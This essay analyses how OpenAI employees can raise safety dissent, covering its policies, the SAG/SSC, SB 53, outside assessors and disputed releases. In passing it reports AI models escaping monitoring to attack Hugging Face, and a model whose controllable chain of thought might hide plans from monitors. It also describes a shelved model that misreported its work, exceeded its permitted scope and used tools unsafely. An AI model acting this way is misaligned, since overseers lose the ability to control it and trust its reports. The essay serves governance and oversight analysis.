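The content of a report can still give its author away. For example, perhaps four people know the true detection rate of the engineer's monitoring tool, which the Safeguards Report overrates. Once Compliance asks about that rate, his manager could guess which of them complained. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. It left that rule out in 2026, although it still shares the information in a report only with people who need to know it. The old rule would help the engineer more than the promise about metadata does, and there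 seems to be no good reason not to have both.

Employees can report misconduct to a manager, Human Resources, Legal or Compliance, among others, instead of using the Integrity Line. OpenAI prefers that they raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because such concerns often need a lot of context, but employees can escalate to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

Evaluators who set up a group chat on an outside app to compare notes before raising a concern could be reported themselves, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include using communication channels it hasn't approved.

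### What happens to a report

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The findings then go to "the appropriate manager", who decides the outcome with the investigator.

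This procedure suits a complaint that a team leader hid a bad test result, but it is less suited to a complaint about the chief executive, who reports only to the board. OpenAI says it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. It presumably would if the chief executive were accused, but the policy doesn't require it to.

AI Safety Concerns follow a different process, in which Compliance and subject-matter experts consider whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If so, they can conclude that the company has handled the concern properly. Otherwise, they can escalate it to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC.

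The SAG is a good place to send evidence it hasn't seen, but an employee complaining that the SAG ignored evidence would want her report to go to the SSC, which can halt a release. She can't choose where it goes, because Compliance and the experts decide which destination is "appropriate".

The experts may also have a stake in the answer. For a concern about biology, the natural person to consult is the research lead for biology and chemistry, whose own team may have produced the disputed results. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases and could easily do the same for safety concerns, but the policy doesn't mention such a check.

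OpenAI also sets no deadline for the review. It can release a model within days of a decision, so an employee who uses the hotline may not get an answer until the model is public. Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review has finished, but the answer may not contain much, since Compliance shares outcomes "to the extent appropriate".

### When every procedure was followed

The hardest case for this system is an evaluator who thinks the SAG simply got the answer wrong. Suppose she tests whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. Its scores fall just below the indicative threshold, but she has watched it guide a beginner through a laboratory problem that her tests don't score. She describes this in the Capabilities Report. The SAG reads and discusses the report, finds the model below High and documents its reasons. The chief executive then approves the release.

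Nobody has broken the framework. OpenAI wrote that a threshold finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the SAG could weigh her observation and still say no. An investigator could check that the tests took place, that the report included her observation and that the group considered it, but would find no violation, because the framework allows for bad judgements made in good faith.

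She can still report her concern. The 2026 policy requires only a reasonable belief that a safety concern needs further attention, and one of OpenAI's examples is "emerging risk from new model capabilities". But the review would cover whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. In her case they did, so Compliance could close the matter without anyone having considered whether she was right. OpenAI also asks staff to reflect on whether a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated, and tells them that if it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

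That is sensible advice about office life, but it's less reassuring when the model might help someone start an epidemic, since a well-intentioned, well-debated decision can still be a mistake.

Small changes to the facts would give her a much stronger case:

- If her manager had cut the observation from the report because it seemed minor, the SAG would have decided without it, and Compliance would have good reason to escalate.
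- If he had cut it to get the model through, that would probably be misconduct, and OpenAI would investigate.
- If she had seen the model do it only after the decision, the SAG would have new evidence to consider.

So her best approach is to explain what the SAG didn't know, which means first finding out what it did know. She can request a summary of its recommendation, but the summary doesn't have to include the reasoning.

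The engineer with the monitoring tool is in a better position, because his complaint is about a number that someone can check by running the tests again. If the tool catches 80 per cent of attacks and the Safeguards Report gives 98 per cent, the SAG relied on a false figure and ought to look again, whatever it then decides.

There's a decent argument for not using the hotline to settle disagreements over judgement. Compliance staff lack the expertise to decide a question about virology, for example, and if anyone who lost an argument could have it reheard, staff could use the hotline for the kind of filibuster that OpenAI ruled out for the SAG. But other organisations have found a middle course. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel that had no part in the decision reviews the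 merits, and the employee can propose a panel member and appeal against the result. OpenAI could do something similar for disputed threshold findings. It would need enough qualified people who hadn't worked on the model, which may be the main difficulty because only a few specialists at the company know each subject.

### Protection against retaliation

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, helps someone else raise one or takes part in an investigation. Retaliation includes demotion, dismissal and a pattern of isolating someone. People who retaliate can lose their jobs.

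"Honest feedback or performance management" doesn't count as retaliation, however. Every employer needs that exception, but it covers most of the ways a manager might discreetly punish someone. If an evaluator reports a concern in March and gets a poor review in June, she would have to show that the review was dishonest.

An employee who reports a concern anonymously will struggle to prove that OpenAI punished her for it if the company never knew who made the report. If she gives her name, she is easier to punish but has a better case if that happens. OpenAI offers to contact people 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation or harassment, to ask whether they have suffered for speaking up. It doesn't offer this after the review of a safety concern.

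The policy also protects reports to public authorities, such as the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, and staff don't have to tell OpenAI first. Journalists aren't on the list, and OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct. In the post announcing the revision, also titled OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company said that confidentiality agreements still barred current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. Details of how a model behaves before release could well be a trade secret. In the EU, staff may have some protection for going public if, for example, an earlier report got no proper response in time or the danger is imminent.

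### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, gives some employees rights that OpenAI's policy doesn't spell out. As enacted in 2025, it requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show it to that person.

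The law covers fewer people than the policy does. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing injury. The evaluator and the engineer would almost certainly qualify. A designer who noticed something alarming probably wouldn't, and neither would most contractors.

It also covers a narrower range of risks. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading control. This threshold is still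 far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

| | OpenAI's policy on safety concerns | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone working for OpenAI | Employees whose job includes critical safety risks | Staff in general |
| Which risks | Any harm from OpenAI's technology | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Systemic risks |
| What the reporter hears | That the review has ended | Monthly updates | Nothing specified |
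| Who else must hear | Nobody in particular | Officers and directors, each quarter | Nobody in particular |

SB 53 serves the evaluator who lost a fair argument rather well. She can report a sincere belief in a specific and substantial danger without alleging a breach. The directors should then see her objection within about three months, even if Compliance thinks the matter is closed. That is too slow to stop a launch, but OpenAI can still withdraw or restrict a model it hosts. A SAG member in the minority could presumably use the same channel if their job includes assessing these risks, but they would not stay anonymous for long in such a small group.

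OpenAI may already send the monthly updates and quarterly reports under an internal procedure, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions them. But most employees will read the policy rather than the statute, and the evaluator wouldn't learn from the policy alone that the directors had to see her report. OpenAI does refer to SB 53 in the policy, where it tells staff they can use the attorney general's hotline to report breaches of the act or potentially catastrophic safety issues.

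In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he described as some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. An employee who calls his office now is speaking to people who are suing her employer. They will be interested, but she may feel more disloyal than she would have a year earlier.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less of companies that sign it. They commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the code lists signs of one, such as letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, having internal reporting channels that people use, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about those risks. These are examples, so a company could omit one and still argue that its culture was healthy. The code adds the idea that challenging a decision is valuable even when nobody has broken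 a rule. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. An employee worried that a model was dangerously persuasive could cite the code and the Raising Concerns Policy, but would find no threshold for persuasion in the framework.

### How much staff use the hotline

When OpenAI announced the revised policy in January 2026, it didn't say how many reports the Integrity Line had received since April 2024, how many concerned AI safety, or whether any had changed a decision about a model.

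A total alone would be hard to interpret anyway. Five safety reports in a year could mean that staff settle most disagreements in meetings, as OpenAI hopes, or that they don't trust the hotline. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, though this claim is about the industry, not OpenAI in particular. The number of safety concerns Compliance had escalated to the SAG and the SSC, and how long each review took, would be more useful, and OpenAI could publish both without exposing anyone. SB 53 also requires California's attorney general to report each year, from 2027, on what covered employees have told that office, in anonymous and aggregated form. Those reports will cover the whole industry and include only concerns that employees took outside their companies.

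### Talking to the embedded assessors

Since November 2026 some employees have also been able to talk to outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced the first four, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols in the post cover employee discussions, attestation, oversight and dispute resolution.

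Attestation means that OpenAI formally confirms something an assessor has heard from its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a review by thezvi, includes Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unflattering.

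How well this serves a dissenter depends on what she knows. If the engineer tells Apollo that his tool misses one attack in five, Apollo may be able to test the tool and publish the result. But Apollo couldn't use an experiment to confirm a colleague's claim that three SAG members thought the model had High capability. It would need the documents or OpenAI's attestation. The right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly, although readers might learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something.

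She also has to be able to speak to an assessor. OpenAI controls which staff Apollo can talk to, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that it also limits Transluce to pre-approved researchers. OpenAI told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. That helps if a conversation over lunch turns serious, but it means the company finds out that the conversation took place.

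An employee who speaks to an assessor outside the approved arrangements takes a risk. The Raising Concerns Policy protects reports to public authorities, which don't include assessors, so OpenAI could treat the conversation as an unauthorised disclosure to a third party. Staff have a recent example in mind, since the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a cautious colleague would now ask permission first. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

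Some restrictions are reasonable, since the assessors see unreleased models and training data that a rival or a foreign government would want, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. The assessors also have their own work to do. Apollo has six people at the company for only four months, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. As thezvi's review points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what an employee reporting a breach would want an outsider to do.

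Transluce may come closest. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. If assessors follow a result from the test to the decision, they might notice where an evaluator's objection was left out, even if she never spoke to them.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommended more than this first phase provides: continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways for assessors to escalate their findings. For OpenAI's staff, the most valuable of these would be an escalation route that lets assessors take a concern directly to the SSC, because the directors could then hear it without Compliance or the chief executive passing it on.

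## What known disputes over releases show

The best-documented disputes over OpenAI releases date from 2023, before the Preparedness Framework and the SAG existed. They concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed new models. Many details came out in spring 2026, when former executives and directors testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California.

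### The Deployment Safety Board

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026).

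The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told an expert witness, Schizer, that he expected to prove Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was giving an opinion on assumed facts, not establishing them. So there is sworn testimony that Altman misreported the legal advice, but only Molo's contention that the model was released without a review.

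Altman, who also testified, said Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. These are reasons to distrust Musk's motives, but they don't rebut Murati's account of what Altman told her.

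Murati's account calls for some caution. She now runs a rival company, and she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", which makes it sound less like a safety complaint. There may also have been an honest misunderstanding, if a lawyer said that the model probably didn't need a review and Altman repeated this as a firm decision. But Murati also complained more broadly that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her sworn answer about a specific conversation is fairly strong evidence because she checked the claim with a lawyer, though Kwon's own account would be stronger.

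Press summaries of the trial may also contain errors. Khaleej Times reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government reports, apparently by mistake, that she said it about Musk.

Murati raised her doubt informally by asking a lawyer. This worked as a check because she was senior enough to know whom to ask and to get an answer. Most staff would have found it harder. An unnamed former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one person's experience, but someone in that position could hardly have noticed that a model had skipped a review.

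The SAG's power to decide whether unclear cases are covered would now help with a misunderstanding, but only if someone asked the group. If the chief executive told colleagues that the answer was already clear, nobody would see a reason to ask. And because Leadership can now decide without the SAG, a chief executive who wanted to skip the group wouldn't need to claim that the lawyers had approved doing so.

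### The India launch

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that test versions of ChatGPT launched in India through the partnership with Microsoft without initial safety or board approval. She said this was a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes, according to Courthouse News. "Board" could mean the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) or the board of directors. Launching without the DSB's approval would mean that nobody had done the required safety review, while launching without the directors' approval might mean only that nobody had told them.

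TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the model as GPT-4 and describes the launch as one of the red flags that led the nonprofit's board to fire Altman in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. This is a fair point against Musk, but it doesn't show that anyone had approved the launch.

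The directors had the strongest channel for dissent because they could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman, but he was back in less than a week. The India launch was only one of their reasons. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Any milder steps he took during that year didn't prevent the crisis.

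The framework that OpenAI published a month after Altman's dismissal gave directors the power to reverse a single decision without dismissing the person who made it. That power might have been enough to resolve a dispute over one launch. It would have been much less useful if the directors' real concern was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, because they would need accurate information to know which decisions to reverse.

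### Complaints about testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about the report, a company spokesperson said that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it wasn't "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson didn't say how many days the testing took. Obsolete's account doesn't name anyone inside the company who objected or identify the channel they used, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles dissent.

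The complaint is still worth taking seriously, because short testing can weaken a dissenter's case before the SAG meets. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum testing time, so a tester who gets four days instead of four months has no obvious breach to report. The tester may also have no alarming results to show the SAG, because there wasn't enough time to find them. The tester's best option is to write in the Capabilities Report that the results are less reliable than they look.

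OpenAI has published a caveat of this kind from an outside tester. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether GPT-6 Astra's abilities could help it escape monitoring. In the model's system card, OpenAI reported that AISI couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. AISI didn't object to the release, though, and made no claim about how well OpenAI could monitor the model overall.

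Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a related complaint in April 2025. He was "overall happy" with the new framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to perform better in certain risky domains. His complaint is better evidence than the report on testing time, because he put his name to it and anyone can compare the two versions of the framework. But he objected on social media after leaving OpenAI, so his complaint doesn't show whether anyone made the same argument to the SAG when it reviewed the change.

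OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before it published a safety report that described the tool as a frontier model. The delay kept outsiders from checking the tests before launch, but it doesn't show that the SAG's review was late.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

The most important recent decisions concern GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 that the model might be Critical, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the company's stricter security controls. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the designation, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

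The limits probably cost OpenAI some money. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI is counting on income from selling defensive cybersecurity tools, and has made those sales a top priority for the new head of its revenue team. A company that gives up some early sales in that market is probably taking the risk at least somewhat seriously.

It is much harder to tell whether any dissent contributed to the decision. The table shows whether OpenAI's announcements, and the press reports on a later model, mention the SAG, the SSC or a disagreement.

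| Announcement (2026) | SAG | SSC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: warning about Astra | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| 1 September: Critical designation and limited access | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| 3 September: safety overview at launch | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| 3 September: system card, on whether the safeguards suffice | Made a recommendation | No mention | No mention |
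| 28 September: press reports on shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No mention | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), like the two earlier posts, attributes every decision to "we". The SAG's recommendation in the system card covers only the safeguards for the public launch and does not identify who first judged that Astra might be Critical or who chose to restrict access.

The post also doesn't show who approved further training. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had put on hold. It had first set stricter safety and security requirements for such runs. Since a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, restarting the run was itself an important safety decision. A SAG member could reasonably have thought that OpenAI restarted it too early or waited too long. The post doesn't show whether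 anyone asked the group.

Reasonable people could disagree about Astra's safety. It was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). In one test, the models had to follow an instruction about how to write this reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to hide a bad plan from a monitor that reads it.

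OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The sentence doesn't specify the limit, and one adviser might think Astra had already passed it. Another might answer that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, so there was less for the monitors to catch. OpenAI made the second argument in the system card, writing that its alignment evaluations made it confident about releasing the model.

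Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the part of the card that describes those evaluations. In the change log, OpenAI explains that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. So OpenAI added caveats to the evidence it had cited for its confidence. A SAG member, another employee or an outside reader may have told the company that the original text was too reassuring, but the card's writers may equally have noticed the problem themselves. Of everything public about the launch, this revision looks most like a response to an objection, but it doesn't show that anyone objected.

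The cautious parts of the release don't show whether the SAG was divided, either. Once OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical, its framework required strong safeguards. Its models had attacked Hugging Face weeks before, so customers and regulators were paying attention. OpenAI could have published the same announcement whether everyone in the SAG wanted a restricted release or half of them merely settled for one.

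### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and most of the known details come from its interview with Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It didn't always report accurately what it had done. It could also continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used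 outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

The model had also improved at persisting when a task became hard. Jain told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Jain was describing a technical problem and didn't say that colleagues had disagreed about it, though people who build products and people who test safety could easily weigh that trade-off differently.

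NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes the closest thing to a known objection. It relays that OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problematic behaviour. This suggests that a bad test result reached people who could act on it, but it doesn't show that the researchers had to overcome any resistance. If they reported the results, Jain agreed with them, and the chief executive agreed with Jain, then nobody needed a formal route for dissent. A harder test of how OpenAI handles dissent would be a case in which the safety staff wanted to stop a launch and the chief executive didn't.

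The Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories also don't cover dishonesty about completed work or a habit of exceeding instructions. A model could do both constantly and still be below High in all three, so the SAG would have no grounds to find that the behaviour had crossed a threshold.

When a model has dangerous cyber abilities, this behaviour matters under the framework because the safeguards have to cover the model acting against its operators' intentions. As the successor to a Critical model, GPT-6.1 Astra probably needed a SAG review before release. But the "bar" Jain described was about staying within scope and communicating honestly with users, which might be a separate standard for products. If so, her team could have recommended stopping the launch before the SAG had considered it. An objection to that decision from someone who thought the model was good enough to ship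 might never have reached the SAG either.

### Which disagreements become public

In these cases, nearly everyone who publicly described an objection under their own name had already left OpenAI. Murati, Sutskever and Campbell testified as former employees, and Adler posted as one. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, said as he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who resigned that October after more than six years, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving.

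Employees who lose an argument they care about are more likely to leave than those who win, and former employees are freer to talk. An engineer who gets a launch delayed by a week has little reason to tell a journalist, and might lose her job if she did. So the public hears about dissent that failed far more often than dissent that succeeded.

Public cases can give a badly distorted picture if mishandled disputes are more likely to become public. Suppose OpenAI staff have 100 disagreements about releases, and the company handles 90 of them well. If three of those 90 become public, and five of the other ten do, outsiders will see eight cases, five of them failures. They would conclude that the company usually handles disagreements badly, when it handles 90% of them well. These numbers are invented, and the true success rate could be far lower, but outsiders couldn't work it out from the eight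 public cases.

But fear can hide the worst failures. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers restricted what many former employees could say, so some earlier disputes may never have become public. The public also doesn't hear from people who lose an argument and stay because they need the salary or hope to win the next one.

The evidence about the 2023 disputes was selected in an even stranger way. Testimony about Altman's conversations with Murati came out at trial because Musk sued and his lawyers wanted evidence that Altman was untrustworthy. They had no reason to ask about the times he accepted a safety objection. OpenAI's lawyers might have asked, but they were defending a case about charitable purpose and may have preferred to talk about Musk.

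OpenAI's own announcements have the opposite bias. The company has much more reason to announce that it held back a model because of safety tests than that it released one its advisers wanted to hold back. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't simply balance out the 2023 testimony, and it can't simply be taken as evidence that OpenAI has improved since then.

No current or former SAG member appears to have publicly described a disagreement within the group. Members may usually agree, they may disagree often and handle it well, or they may be keeping quiet about arguments they lost.

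Some safety failures involve no known dissent. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. An engineer may have warned about this and been ignored, but if everyone involved made the same mistake, there was no objection to bring to the SAG, the hotline or the board.
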